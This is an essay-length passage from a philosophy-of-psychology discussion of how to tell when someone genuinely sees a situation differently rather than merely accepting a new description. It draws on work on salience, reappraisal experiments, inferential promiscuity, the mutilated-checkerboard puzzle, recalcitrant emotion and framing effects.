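A good test would come unannounced, some time after the request, and would present the person with the situation before asking any questions. Zehtner and colleagues came close to this. They did not warn participants that the pictures would return, and they waited until the end to ask which instruction had accompanied each picture and whether the participant had used the same strategy again.

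## Attention and salience

When the employee sees the supervisor's message again, some details stand out to her before anyone asks her about it. She may notice that he didn't thank her, or that he sent it between two meetings. A shift in salience could therefore show that she sees the message differently. But she can also learn to describe the message as hasty without anything new standing out to her.

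The philosopher Ronald de Sousa made salience central to his theory of emotion. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), he proposed that emotions fix patterns of salience. They make some facts stand out, some questions seem worth pursuing and some inferences come readily, while other possibilities hardly occur to the person. People know far more than they can consider at once, and logic doesn't determine what to consider first. De Sousa thought that emotions do. If he is right, the way the missing thanks stand out to the employee is part of being hurt, not merely a result of it.

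### Prominence and centrality

An account of salience also has to cover construals that involve little emotion, and *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (Camp, 2019) offers one that does. A characterisation, in Camp's terms, is a person's intuitive way of thinking about a particular subject. It combines facts, images and feelings, and gives some more weight than others. A perspective is an open-ended disposition to form characterisations. The employee's view of this message is a characterisation. If she would also feel brushed off by a short email from the accounts department or a quick nod in the lift, she has a perspective that produces such characterisations.

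Camp distinguishes two ways a feature can matter. Prominence is how readily a person notices and recalls the feature. This depends partly on how useful the feature is for classifying things in the context, and partly on how much it stands out from the background. A three-word email is striking from a man who usually writes a page, but not from one who never writes more than five words. Centrality is how much a feature helps explain the subject's other features. A rough test is how much a person's thinking about the subject would have to change if she stopped believing it had the feature.

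The employee could know the same six facts whether she sees contempt or haste. The table ranks these facts in a plausible order of prominence for each construal, with 1 as the most prominent.

| Fact | Seen as contempt | Seen as haste |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is three words long. | 1 | 1 |
| It does not thank her. | 2 | 5 |
| She spent weeks on the report. | 3 | 4 |
| He never asked about the report while she was writing it. | 4 | 6 |
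| He approved it without changes. | 5 | 3 |
| He sent the reply between two meetings. | 6 | 2 |

Both columns list the length of the reply first, because almost anyone would notice a three-word answer to weeks of work. So if the colleague sees her staring at the reply, he learns nothing about which way she takes it. He would learn more from whether she mentions the thanks or the meetings.

How central each fact is also changes. If she sees contempt, she takes the fact that he never asked about the report to show that he had no interest in her work, which explains why he wrote so little, didn't thank her and approved the report without suggesting changes. The meetings explain nothing, since he always has meetings. If she sees haste, the meetings explain why the reply is short and has no thanks or comments, and his earlier silence is unrelated. Learning that both meetings were cancelled would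 upset her whole view of the message if she had seen haste, but would hardly affect it if she had seen contempt.

A feature can be prominent without being central. Camp's example is Donald Trump's hair, which may stand out in her thinking about him even if she doesn't think it explains anything. Similarly, the employee notices the length of the supervisor's reply first, but other facts have to explain it.

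### Accepting a description without the reordering

"He was in a hurry" can serve as what Camp calls a frame, a phrase or image that offers a way of organising one's thoughts about a subject. The employee can accept the sentence as true and still think first of the missing thanks. She could do so even if she accepted everything in the table's right-hand column, including that the meetings deserve more notice than the thanks and that they explain the rest. Camp grants that someone could in principle state the whole content of a characterisation, including what is prominent and what is central, but holds that endorsing this content is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the characterisation. Having it requires that the person's attention, explanations and responses actually follow that structure, at least for the moment.

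A person can endorse a frame without it shaping how she thinks. Camp mentions people's first encounter with Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to represent interactions between particles. A student can accept that the diagrams are apt before they guide her thinking at all. A frame can also shape a person's thinking without her endorsement. A slur or stereotype, for example, can affect how she thinks of someone even while she rejects it and wishes it didn't.

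Camp explains this partly by the different roles of concepts and characterisations. Concepts must stay fairly stable across contexts, or a person could not hold the same belief on two occasions or change her mind about it. Characterisations shift easily with mood, wording and the order in which information arrives. The employee may therefore believe all week that her supervisor was in a hurry, while the lack of thanks bothers her on Monday, hardly crosses her mind on Wednesday and bothers her again on Friday.

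Taking up a perspective is even less like accepting a claim, since in Camp's view a perspective has no content to accept. Her example is evangelical Protestants. In a 2008 Pew survey, 51% of evangelical Christians said that belief in another religion can lead to eternal life, while 95% of the evangelical leaders in a 2011 survey considered such views incompatible with being a good evangelical. Camp thinks that the dissenters still share the evangelical perspective, because they notice, care about and explain many of the same things as the orthodox. Her interpretation is plausible, but the surveys establish only the disagreement about doctrine.

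People have some control over their characterisations. According to Camp, they can cultivate a new one by directing their attention to some features and away from others, and it may then "click" suddenly or dawn gradually. The colleague could try to help the employee do this by pointing to the time on the message and reminding the employee about the meetings. A shift in attention can therefore help produce a new construal as well as result from one, which makes experiments on attention harder to interpret.

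### The attentional blink

When people look for two targets in a rapid series of pictures, they often miss the second if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. The more attention the first target takes up, the more often people miss the second.

*Regulating the blink* used this effect to study pictures that people had already reinterpreted. The analysis covered 25 healthy adults. They first reinterpreted one kind of unpleasant picture, such as people crying, to make it less negative, and simply looked at another kind, such as people with injuries. For a picture of a man being beaten, the training suggested that the police would soon step in and he would be unhurt. The participants then watched series of pictures, each shown for 90 milliseconds. The first target was a picture of people, and the second, three pictures later, was a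 building or landscape turned on its side. Afterwards they reported which way the building or landscape was turned.

People detected the second target less often after unpleasant pictures they had reinterpreted than after those they had only looked at, by 6.7 percentage points (p = .033). The researchers had expected the reverse, reasoning that if reappraisal had permanently made a picture less upsetting, the picture should take up less attention. Yet the same people later rated the reinterpreted pictures as more pleasant, by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale. The researchers suggest that people first saw each reinterpreted picture in its original sense and then recalled the new interpretation, which used up attention they needed for the second target.

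If so, the participants were like an employee who opens the message, feels brushed off, and then remembers that the sender was in a hurry. Their attention would have changed because they were recalling a new description, so a change in attention can even be a sign that someone still sees the situation the old way.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The 6.7-point difference comes from the first two of four sessions with this timing, as the researchers excluded the other two because people's performance had improved with practice. The reinterpreted pictures may also have held attention simply because people had thought harder about them earlier. The researchers point out that people put more effort into making neutral pictures seem negative, yet those pictures had no such effect on detection. But this is also a problem for their own explanation, since people should have had to retrieve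 the negative interpretations as well. They reply that these reinterpretations probably hadn't worked, and the ratings give this some support.

Participants had reinterpreted only nine of the 15 pictures in a category. The other six had no measurable effect on detection, and participants did not rate them as more pleasant than comparable pictures from the category they had only looked at. In Camp's terms, the participants had at most formed new characterisations of particular pictures. A new perspective on crying people would have extended to the pictures they had not reinterpreted, though with 25 participants the study could have missed a small effect of this kind.

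### Where people look

The attentional blink measures how much attention a whole picture takes up. To find out which parts of it stand out, researchers track people's eyes instead. In *Gaze fixations predict brain activation during the voluntary regulation*, van Reekum, Johnstone and colleagues (2007) recorded older adults' eye movements and brain activity as they reappraised unpleasant pictures. People trying to feel less negative spent less time looking at the emotional parts, and differences in gaze accounted for nearly 35% of the variation in the amygdala's response. This raised the possibility that reappraisal works largely by making people look away.

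Later experiments have had conflicting results on where people look when reappraisal succeeds. In *Look Before You Regulate* (2011), Bebko, Franconeri and colleagues showed 84 young adults pictures for ten seconds each. Forty reinterpreted the pictures and 44 hid their facial expressions. Across both groups, those whose feelings improved more looked more at the emotional areas, but the correlation was only .19 and was significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test. It was not significant among the 40 reappraisers alone.

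In *Reappraisal and Distraction Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Associated with Distinct Patterns*, Strauss, Ossenfort and Whearty (2016) compared reinterpretation with distraction, in which people thought of something unrelated, such as a geometric shape. Twenty-five students saw each picture for five seconds. Both methods reduced negative feelings by about the same amount. Compared with when they simply watched, the students spent less time looking at the most upsetting areas during distraction and more during reinterpretation, though during reinterpretation they began to look away in the third second. Students who looked less at these areas in the last three seconds reported feeling better, whichever method they were using.

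The disagreement may come partly from the timing. Strauss and colleagues suggest that people with ten seconds may return to the upsetting areas to improve a reinterpretation that isn't working. More generally, reinterpretation need not affect gaze in the same way every time. Both research groups gave the example of a picture of crying outside or inside a church, which a viewer might first take for mourning at a funeral and then reinterpret as tears of joy at a wedding. The tears are prominent either way, and a viewer who now sees joy may look at them just as long while explaining them differently. An eye tracker can give some evidence of prominence because it records where people look, but it doesn't record how they explain what they see.

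### Redirected gaze

When gaze and feeling change together, the new feeling may come from looking elsewhere rather than from a new construal. Ferri and Hajcak, in *Neural mechanisms associated with reappraisal and attentional deployment*, describe shifting attention within an emotional scene as effective for reducing negative feelings. Strauss and colleagues found something similar when they checked which areas of their pictures were most upsetting. Twelve students who saw the full pictures rated their negative feelings at an average of 3.69 on a five-point scale. Another 12, who saw the pictures with those areas blacked out, averaged 2.91 without being asked to reinterpret anything. The employee might also feel better if a sticky note covered the three words, but she would not see them any differently.

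To separate the two explanations, researchers can control where people look while they reappraise. In *Seeing, Thinking, and Feeling*, Urry (2010) asked 54 people to increase their emotional response to unpleasant pictures, decrease it, or simply view the pictures, always directing their gaze to a small area of each picture. Reappraising to decrease the response still lowered ratings of emotional intensity. It also reduced activity in the frowning muscle, but only when people were looking at an arousing part of the picture.

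Because a fixed gaze is unnatural, Bebko, Franconeri and colleagues had people follow a small circle as it moved between three negative or three neutral areas of each picture in *Attentional Deployment Is Not Necessary for Successful Emotion Regulation via Cognitive Reappraisal* (2014). Negative feelings fell by 1.14 points on a seven-point scale in the 43 people who reinterpreted the pictures while following the circle, and by 1.30 points in the 40 who did so while looking freely. The difference was not significant. But the people who looked freely came from the 2011 experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

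The comparison within the group that followed the circle avoids this problem. Reappraisal helped about as much whether the circle led people to negative areas or neutral ones. When the same people responded naturally, their ratings were only 0.33 points lower for neutral areas than for negative ones. Looking at neutral areas may have helped a little, but reappraisal helped considerably more.

These experiments make it unlikely that reappraisal works only by moving the eyes. Gaze may still contribute, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Participants' ratings may also partly reflect what the instructions led them to expect. Even when an experiment controls gaze, a person can look straight at a crying face while thinking about a geometric shape, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that distraction would work in this way too.

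A better experiment would control where everyone looked at first and have one group reinterpret the pictures, another think of something unrelated and a third simply view them. Some days later, all three groups would see the pictures again and look wherever they liked. If only those who had reinterpreted the church scene as a wedding now looked for confetti, neither distraction nor where they had first looked could easily explain it. They might still be looking for things that go with the remembered word "wedding", but retrieval impaired performance in the attentional-blink experiment, which suggests one way to check for this.

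## Inferences nobody asked for

The employee has a meeting with her supervisor the morning after his message. She will probably expect him to be cold if she still sees contempt in "Fine. Send it." If she now sees haste, she may expect him to be friendly, although her colleague said only that the supervisor was busy and never mentioned the meeting.

Her expectation is an unprompted inference if nobody requested it, the new description does not state it, and she would not have reached it under the old construal. Many of her other conclusions would fail one of these conditions. If the colleague asks how she thinks the meeting will go and she says "Fine, I suppose", he has requested the inference. If she remarks that the supervisor must have had very little time, she is only saying "hurry" in more words. If she expects the client to have the report by evening, she could have concluded the same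 while still reading "Send it" as contemptuous.

The colleague will find it hardest to check what the employee would have concluded under the old construal. Perhaps the supervisor is pleasant in every meeting, so she would have expected him to be pleasant under either construal. Experimenters can compare people who heard the new description with people who did not, but the colleague can observe only one employee, and can at best remember what she expected before he spoke.

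An unprompted inference only has to be something the employee concludes from the man's haste together with whatever else she believes about him. It need not be logically valid, since a man can be rushed on Monday and rude on Tuesday. There is no end to such conclusions. In the example from *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, a person who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to conclude that there is beer in the house, that there is something in the fridge, and so on. This helps the colleague, because he can supply the phrase "in a hurry" but not everything that follows from it, so the employee must work out most of the consequences herself.

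### Supposing and concluding

She can also work out consequences without accepting any of them. "Suppose he was in a hurry," says the colleague. She replies that in that case he had no time to write comments, so he probably still has some and will send them next week. She only has to believe the conditional that if he was in a hurry, he will probably send comments next week. She can believe this while being certain that he had the whole afternoon free. To conclude from it that comments are coming, she has to accept that he was in a hurry.

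The difference shows in what she does with the conclusion. If she has really drawn it, she keeps Thursday afternoon free for revisions and warns the client that a second version may follow. If she was only supposing, she doesn't plan for the comments and has forgotten them by the time she gets back to her desk.

### Beliefs that combine

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) explains why a conclusion drawn in earnest can affect so much of a person's other thinking. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable other beliefs. By contrast, subdoxastic states, which carry information and help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves, lead to only a narrow range of conclusions.

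One of his examples is grammar. Suppose the mechanism a woman uses to understand her language stores a grammatical rule she has never heard of. She then comes to believe that if her language has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that he is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't combine with her new belief. A linguist who already believed that the language had the rule would probably draw that conclusion from the same new belief.

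Stich also cites an experiment in which the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl, identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men regularly found her more attractive in that photograph but could not say why. Some state in them presumably registered the size of her pupils and affected their judgment. But a man who believed that her earlobes were larger in that photograph would have been unlikely to infer that several of her features were larger, unless he also became aware of her pupils.

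"He was in a hurry" might affect the employee in a similarly narrow way. "Hurry" is a kinder word than "contempt", and thinking of it might make her feel a little warmer towards her supervisor without leading her to any other conclusion. The colleague would therefore learn little from one pleasant effect. He would learn more if she reached several unrelated conclusions, each drawing on a different belief. She might expect comments because she knows her supervisor always has some, stop looking at job advertisements because she had only wanted to get away from him, and decide that his curt note to a friend of hers was probably harmless too.

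But combining with other beliefs is a matter of degree. Some philosophers hold that when people say one thing and act as if they thought another, what they say expresses their belief. One argument for this is that the states behind people's words combine better with their other beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that these states are less sophisticated than they seem, that the states behind people's other behaviour are more sophisticated than they seem, and that neither meets the standard. If that is right, the employee may sincerely say "He was in a hurry" but hardly use it in her thinking, while a contempt she would deny seeing guides much of that thinking.

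The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun described how this can happen in *Cognitive Emotions?* (1984). She argued that the beliefs a person has reflected on and would state are only part of how that person makes sense of the world. Much of the rest is an inarticulate framework of interpretation, and an emotional way of seeing can belong to this framework and organise a person's thoughts in ways that conflict with her stated beliefs. Suppose the employee believes the assistant's story that the supervisor wrote his message while running for a train. She notices him having lunch with a colleague from her team, and it strikes her that he is about to give that colleague her next project. He praises one of her graphs, and she wonders what was wrong with the others. These thoughts don't follow from his having run for a train, but they all make sense if he despises her work.

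She may, however, still believe that he despises it. *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs* argues that emotions usually respond when people's beliefs change, and that some beliefs are as hard to shift as a fear of flying. She would have the same suspicions whether she had failed to give up the belief or had given it up but still saw the situation that way.

A similar problem affects conclusions that fit the new description. Because she trusts the assistant, the employee keeps Thursday free for comments. She does this sincerely and without being asked, and the story about the train doesn't mention Thursday. Yet the message may still look like a brush-off to her, in which case she reached this conclusion under her old construal. Comparing her with someone who had never heard about the train would not reveal this. She should be compared with someone who believes the message was written in haste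 but still sees contempt in it, and such people are hard to identify. Unprompted inferences are therefore better evidence that a person has accepted a description than that she sees the situation that way.

### The mutilated checkerboard

Puzzles make it easier to connect a conclusion with a way of seeing, because a solver may find the answer only after seeing the problem differently. One such puzzle starts with a checkerboard missing two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. The solver has to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board.

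Covering the board looks possible because 31 dominoes cover 62 squares, and a solver who sees the board as 62 places to fill will naturally start trying arrangements. All of them fail. Adjacent squares always differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so if both missing corners are white, the board has 32 black squares and only 30 white ones. Psychologists call this the parity argument.

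In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, McCarthy (1999) defines a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it, and he uses the puzzle as an example. The puzzle is stated in terms of squares and dominoes, with no mention of matching the squares in pairs of opposite kinds. McCarthy deliberately defines the creativity of the solution rather than of the person who gives it, a distinction that matters here too because someone can recite the parity argument from a book.

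Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in *In Search of Insight* (1990), tested whether the look of the board affects how soon people find the argument. They used four versions of the board, with the same puzzle and answer each time. One was blank except for the lines between the squares. Another had squares in two alternating colours. On the third, the words "black" and "pink" alternated from square to square, and on the fourth, "bread" and "butter" did.

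People with the "bread" and "butter" board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank board, and needed fewer hints. The coloured board and the one with "black" and "pink" came in between. The hints make the times harder to interpret, because someone who takes longer despite getting more help is further behind than the times suggest.

The blank board gave solvers less to work with, but the other three all marked the same alternating pattern. They differed in how likely solvers were to pay attention to it. People expect a checkerboard to have two colours and have no reason to think that the colours matter. The words "bread" and "butter" are so odd on a checkerboard that a solver wonders what they are for, and they are also a familiar pair, which suggests matching one with the other. Changing the labels thus helped most when it made solvers attend to the pairing. This is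 an interpretation, because the solution times do not measure attention directly, but it is hard to see what else the word "butter" could have contributed.

*What makes an insight problem?* describes Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception to the general failure of information-processing theories to explain insight. They argued that solvers narrow their search with rules of thumb, such as noticing what stays the same from one failed attempt to the next. A solver with the "bread" and "butter" board may have two squares marked "bread" left over, start again, and be left with two marked "bread" again. Counting the words is then an obvious next step, though nobody has asked for it and the labels don't give the totals, 32 of one kind and 30 of the other. Someone who sees only 62 places to fill has no reason to count. The experimenters did ask for a solution, so only the route to it was unprompted.

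A solver can also reach the right answer without thinking in pairs. The mathematician Shmuel Winograd found a proof that ignores the colours. The top row has seven squares. Each horizontal domino covers two squares of a row, so upright dominoes that extend into the second row must cover an odd number of the seven. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares, so an odd number of upright dominoes must extend into the third row, and so on down the board. These seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of upright dominoes. The same reasoning applied to columns gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total must then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. Someone who knows only that a solver answered "impossible" cannot tell which of these ways of seeing the board the solver used.

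Failing to solve a puzzle is also weak evidence that someone still sees it in the old way. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* tested 168 people on a puzzle that required turning five squares made of sticks into four by moving three sticks. A hint that narrowed the initial search and a hint meant to change how people represented the problem each had little effect on its own. The paper's model explains solutions by the interaction between search and a change of representation. A person may therefore see the problem in a more useful way and still not find which three sticks to move.

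### Fluency and association

Outside puzzles, fluency with a description can produce the same inferences as a new construal. A defence lawyer can work out what would follow if her client had been in a hurry, including things he never thought of, while privately believing he had plenty of time. Anyone who understands a description can do this to some extent.

The other is association. "Hurry" brings "late", "train" and "sorry" to mind because people often use these words together. If the employee says that the supervisor will probably apologise, she may have inferred it from his afternoon or merely moved from one word to the next. Association can also start an inference, as the link between "bread" and "butter" probably did, but nobody could have learned from it that the board had too many squares of one kind.

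An experimenter can control for association by testing distant implications, those that depend on a further fact with no usual connection to the description. In a test based on Stich's Chomsky example, somebody tells the employee a few days after the colleague's suggestion that the supervisor sends every report he likes to the director. If she has accepted that his "Fine" was hurried approval, she may start preparing for the director's questions. "Hurry" has no particular association with directors, so she would have had to combine the new fact with what she already thought.

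The checkerboard allows a stricter version of this test. Suppose a solver now sees the board with two black squares missing from the middle. If she understands the parity argument, she can tell at once that dominoes can't cover it. If she has only learned to connect missing squares with "impossible", she will give the same answer, but she will also give it for a board missing one black square and one white, which dominoes can always cover. A more distant question, with no dominoes to remind her of the earlier answer, is whether a piece that moves one square at a time, along a row or column, can start in one corner of a complete board, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner. It can't, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour. After the 63 moves it needs, it would be on the opposite colour from where it started, but the two corners have the same colour.

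Distant implications are less useful for ruling out fluency, since the lawyer could work them out too. But she works them out because her job requires it, and a task that doesn't mention the topic removes that reason. The experimenter might ask the employee to plan her week and see whether she leaves time for revisions, or show her a short email from the same supervisor to somebody else and ask how she would reply. If the supervisor's haste affects her plan or her reply, she has used it without anyone suggesting it was relevant.

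The experimenter could also offer an incentive to be accurate, such as £20 if the employee correctly predicts whether the supervisor will send comments by Friday. Agreeing with her colleague to be polite could then cost her money. But an incentive encourages her to consult her beliefs, and people can see a situation in a way they don't believe. Roberts's angry parent would not bet that a two-year-old was responsible for what it did. Similarly, the employee might bet that the supervisor was in a hurry, because of the assistant's story, and still expect an insult whenever he emails. It would therefore help to record what she expects when an email arrives, before offering her any money. If she expects an insult and then bets against one, the bet shows what she believes, and the expectation is better evidence of how she sees him.

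## Feeling and motivation

The fourth mark of seeing a situation differently is a change in feeling and motivation. If the employee expects an insult whenever her supervisor emails, for example, she probably also dreads opening the email and leaves it until after lunch. Those reactions should change if she comes to see the emails differently.

On Roberts's theory, feelings should follow a construal that involves a concern, because the concern is part of how the situation looks. The employee sees contempt for work she cares about, without first having to work out whether she minds it, and caring about her work already involves wanting to protect it. A description need not involve such a concern. A man in another department can say "Her supervisor despises her work" and believe it without feeling anything or wanting to do anything about it.

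The psychologist Richard Lazarus drew a similar line between knowledge and appraisal, a person's evaluation of what a situation means for their own well-being. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991), he argued that emotion requires knowledge but that appraisal, unlike knowledge, is enough to cause it. *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (1993) gives an example of a changed appraisal that is close to the employee's case. A man who can reinterpret his wife's demeaning remark as an unintended result of illness or stress at work no longer has a basis for his anger.

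### Before and after a fall on the ice

The philosopher Peter Goldie, taking an example from Michael Stocker, discusses someone who believes that ice is dangerous, slips on it, and from then on fears it. A woman who walks to work across a frozen yard might know in December that the ice is dangerous, and tell her children so, but still cross it whenever she is late. After she falls in January, she grips the railing, her stomach drops when a foot slides, and most mornings she takes the long way round. She would say "That ice is dangerous" in either month, so her description has stayed the same while her feelings and her readiness to act have changed.

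Goldie holds that after the fall she thinks of the ice in a new way, so that the content of her thought has changed, not just the feeling that accompanies it. According to Lacewing, in *Emotion and Cognition*, Goldie's argument depends on what it takes to understand danger. People learn to recognise dangers and to fear them together, and they come to understand danger as something that merits fear. Someone who never responded with fear could grasp only part of the concept, just as a colour-blind person can know where red lies in the spectrum without fully grasping what red is.

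Goldie's argument seems too weak to support his conclusion. The woman had presumably been afraid of dogs or deep water long before December, so she already had the full concept of danger when she crossed the yard without fear. *The Content of Emotional Thoughts* agrees with him that an emotional thought is not a belief with a feeling attached, but finds no good reason in his work to say that its content differs. On this view, "the gorilla is dangerous" can have the same content whether or not the thinker is afraid.

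The fall may also have taught her how little grip her boots have and how hard the ground is, and knowing this could explain some of her caution. One could separate what she learned from how she sees the ice by comparing her with a neighbour who watched the fall and knows the same facts. If the neighbour still strolled across the yard, what she learned would not explain the difference between them.

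### Emotions that outlast a judgment

Feelings can also stay the same when a person's judgment changes. Yip gives the example of Sarah, who decides that John did not offend her but remains angry with him. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists even though the person judges it to be unfounded. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, places recalcitrant emotions on a continuum from phobias to ordinary "emotional lag", such as anger that lingers after someone realises it rested on a mistake. She thinks such breakdowns are a good place to start, because they separate parts of the mind that are hard to tell apart when it is working smoothly.

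Recalcitrant emotion is the standard case of changed words with an unchanged construal. Sarah now sincerely says "He meant no harm", but she is still angry. If her anger depended only on her judgment, it should have gone away. The perceptual explanation is that John's remark still looks like an offence to her, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

Her anger alone does not establish this, however, because an angry person's body takes a while to settle. Sarah might still be agitated enough to snap at the postman ten minutes after she has stopped seeing an offence. If she snaps only at John, and hears a sneer in his next remark too, she probably still sees an offence. A fear of flying that has lasted 20 years is better evidence of a construal than anger that lasts ten minutes, because leftover agitation could not explain the fear.

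A recalcitrant emotion may also be right, and Jones points out that it can correct a poor judgment. The assistant who told the employee about the train may have been covering for the supervisor, in which case the employee's hurt was a better guide than her belief. Her colleague can therefore take the hurt as evidence of how she sees the message, but not that she has misjudged it.

### Knowing that a thought is false

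Therapists see this in patients who say they know a thought is false but don't feel that it is. A woman who thinks she is worthless may go through the evidence with her therapist, including her job, her good friends and her two grown children who ring every Sunday. She concludes that the thought is false but still feels worthless.

What Lacewing calls the standard model of cognitive therapy holds that an unpleasant event leads to negative thoughts, which cause negative emotions, so a therapist who refutes the thoughts should relieve the emotions. But Lacewing reports that some patients still feel the emotion afterwards and have to talk themselves through it. They hold the beliefs that support the emotion less firmly and can now keep it from disrupting what they do. Their words and conduct have changed, and only the feeling suggests that they still see the situation in the old way. Lacewing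 objects to the theory rather than the treatment, since behavioural exercises and the patient's relationship with the therapist may change the patient's experience more directly than argument does.

The psychologists John Teasdale and Philip Barnard offered an explanation of such cases in *Affect, Cognition and Change* (1993). They distinguished propositional meaning, which a sentence can state and which can be true or false, from implicational meaning, which is a person's overall sense of what a situation means. People build this sense from many experiences, and tone of voice, posture and bodily state also contribute, so no single sentence captures it. In their theory, only implicational meaning produces emotion directly. They illustrated the difference with the opening of Keats's "La Belle Dame sans Merci". A flat paraphrase can keep nearly everything the lines state about the pale knight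 by the lake but lose their desolation.

The patient has accepted that she is not worthless, but her sense of worthlessness may come from years of criticism and from habits such as walking with her eyes on the pavement. Accepting one true sentence does little to change that feeling. The employee may have a similar problem. "He was in a hurry" contradicts her belief about one email, but her sense of not counting in this office may come from 50 emails, a closed door and the way people talk over her in meetings.

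This explanation is useful only if psychologists can identify implicational meaning without relying on the emotion it is supposed to produce. Otherwise, "her implicational meaning has not changed" just restates that she still feels worthless. The theory does allow some independent tests. For example, it implies that a change of posture or tone of voice can affect someone's feelings even if the sentence they are thinking stays the same.

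### One film, several commentaries

If feelings depend on construals, people who construe a distressing event differently should feel different degrees of distress. Lazarus and his colleagues at Berkeley tested this with a silent 17-minute film of a ritual among the Arunta of Australia, in which men operate on the genitals of adolescent boys with a piece of flint. In an earlier experiment, the film had raised viewers' heart rate and skin conductance more than a film about corn farming in Iowa. Skin conductance increases when people sweat, so it measures arousal continuously without relying on what they say.

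Speisman, Lazarus and colleagues (1964) showed the film to students and airline executives under four conditions, which Kestenbaum (1982), in *A Study of the Defense Mechanism of Intellectualization*, describes. Some viewers saw it in silence and others heard one of three commentaries:

- The trauma commentary emphasised the pain and danger of the operations.
- The denial commentary played down the harm and presented the ritual as a happy occasion. When a boy is visibly distressed, the narrator says that he is beginning to look forward to the end of the ceremony.
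- The intellectualisation commentary was detached and scientific. At the same moment in the film, the narrator remarks that the "surgical technique while crude is very carefully followed".

According to Themantic Education's *Key Study*, the narrator's voice was flat in all three commentaries, so an alarmed tone can't explain why one was more upsetting than another.

The results were mixed. Average skin conductance was lower with the denial and intellectualisation commentaries than with the trauma commentary, but neither average differed significantly from the average with silence. A difference from silence appeared only when the researchers compared the groups point by point through the film. Heart rate did not differ significantly, and viewers' ratings of their mood and tension afterwards differed little. Summarising several experiments, Lazarus later wrote that the commentaries had "powerful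 effects" on both self-reports and bodily reactions. Kestenbaum's account suggests that this is too strong for the first experiment.

To address the possibility that any voice during the film would relax or distract people, Lazarus and Alfert (1964) turned the denial commentary into an introduction, which one group heard before watching the film in silence. A second group heard the commentary during the film, and a third heard nothing. The introduction reduced both skin conductance and reported distress at least as much as the running commentary did. Viewers with a strong tendency to deny threats reported less distress than other viewers but showed more physical signs of stress, so self-reports alone would have made them seem the calmest.

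It is less clear that the commentaries worked by changing construals. Someone who believes the denial commentary has different beliefs about how much the boys suffer. *A Comparison of Three Cognitive Strategies in the Experimental Reduction of Stress* (Stein, 1975) describes a later experiment in which people were less distressed by a film of workshop accidents if they had heard that the injuries were staged. Almost anyone would be relieved to learn that a man had not really lost a finger, however they had been seeing the accident.

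The intellectualisation commentary is better evidence, because the narrator does not deny that the boys are in pain. But Kestenbaum argues that it directed viewers' attention to surgical technique and away from the boy's face, and looking elsewhere can by itself reduce distress. He also suspected that thinking hard inhibits feeling, whatever the thoughts are about. To test this, he showed just under ten minutes of the film to 48 male students. He told half of them to think about the events and try to understand what the people in the film felt, and the other half just to watch. Skin conductance was lower in the first group, but the difference became significant only after he excluded people with extreme or negative readings. Heart rate and self-reports were inconclusive, so his explanation has little support either.

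One result does favour a change of construal. Stein reports that in the first experiment, people inclined to deny threats benefited more from the denial commentary, and those inclined to intellectualise benefited more from the intellectualisation commentary. Everyone in a group heard the same words, so the words alone could not account for the difference. This difference would make sense if a commentary calms only people who can come to see the film in the way it suggests.

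The viewers in the earlier experiments had not produced these interpretations themselves, which *The self control of emotional reactions to stressful film* (1972) presents as a limit on what those experiments show about everyday life. Its participants were told to watch the workshop accidents with either involvement or detachment. Their self-reports and bodily reactions changed in line with the instructions, though psychologists have recently questioned measures of this kind. Detachment, like distancing, may have weakened only the viewers' concern.

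### Lives saved and lives lost

The commentaries gave viewers things to think about that the silent film did not. In framing experiments, researchers change only the wording of a choice, and people still choose differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes described in terms of lives saved, and another chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths.

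| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved. | There is a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will be. | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die. | There is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 people will. | 22% |

With either wording, the sure option leaves 200 survivors, and so does the gamble on average. Yet most people avoided the risk when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about deaths. Both wordings gave the same facts about the disease, so the wording may have changed how people saw the choice.

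Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect of a frame with the effect of a viewpoint on how things look. One peak may look higher than another from the valley but lower from the ridge. Similarly, someone who reads "saved" starts from 600 deaths and takes the 200 survivors as a rescue, while someone who reads "die" starts from 600 people alive and takes the 400 deaths as a loss. This fits the definition of a construal, since each person grasps the same outcome in terms of something else. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky add that people often feel the pull of both answers even after rereading the two versions and realising that the answers conflict. The effect then resembles recalcitrant emotion, or an illusion that persists after measurement.

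The other explanation is that the wording only triggered a choice rule. On the standard account, which Simply Psychology's *Framing Effect* summarises, each further life saved or lost adds less to how good or bad an outcome seems. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving lives is the square root of their number. Saving 200 is then worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2 (a third of 24.5), so the sure option has the higher value. If losses follow the same curve, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths as about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. Someone could calculate both answers using the words "saved" and "die" only to decide which numbers to enter, without seeing anything as a rescue or feeling anything about it.

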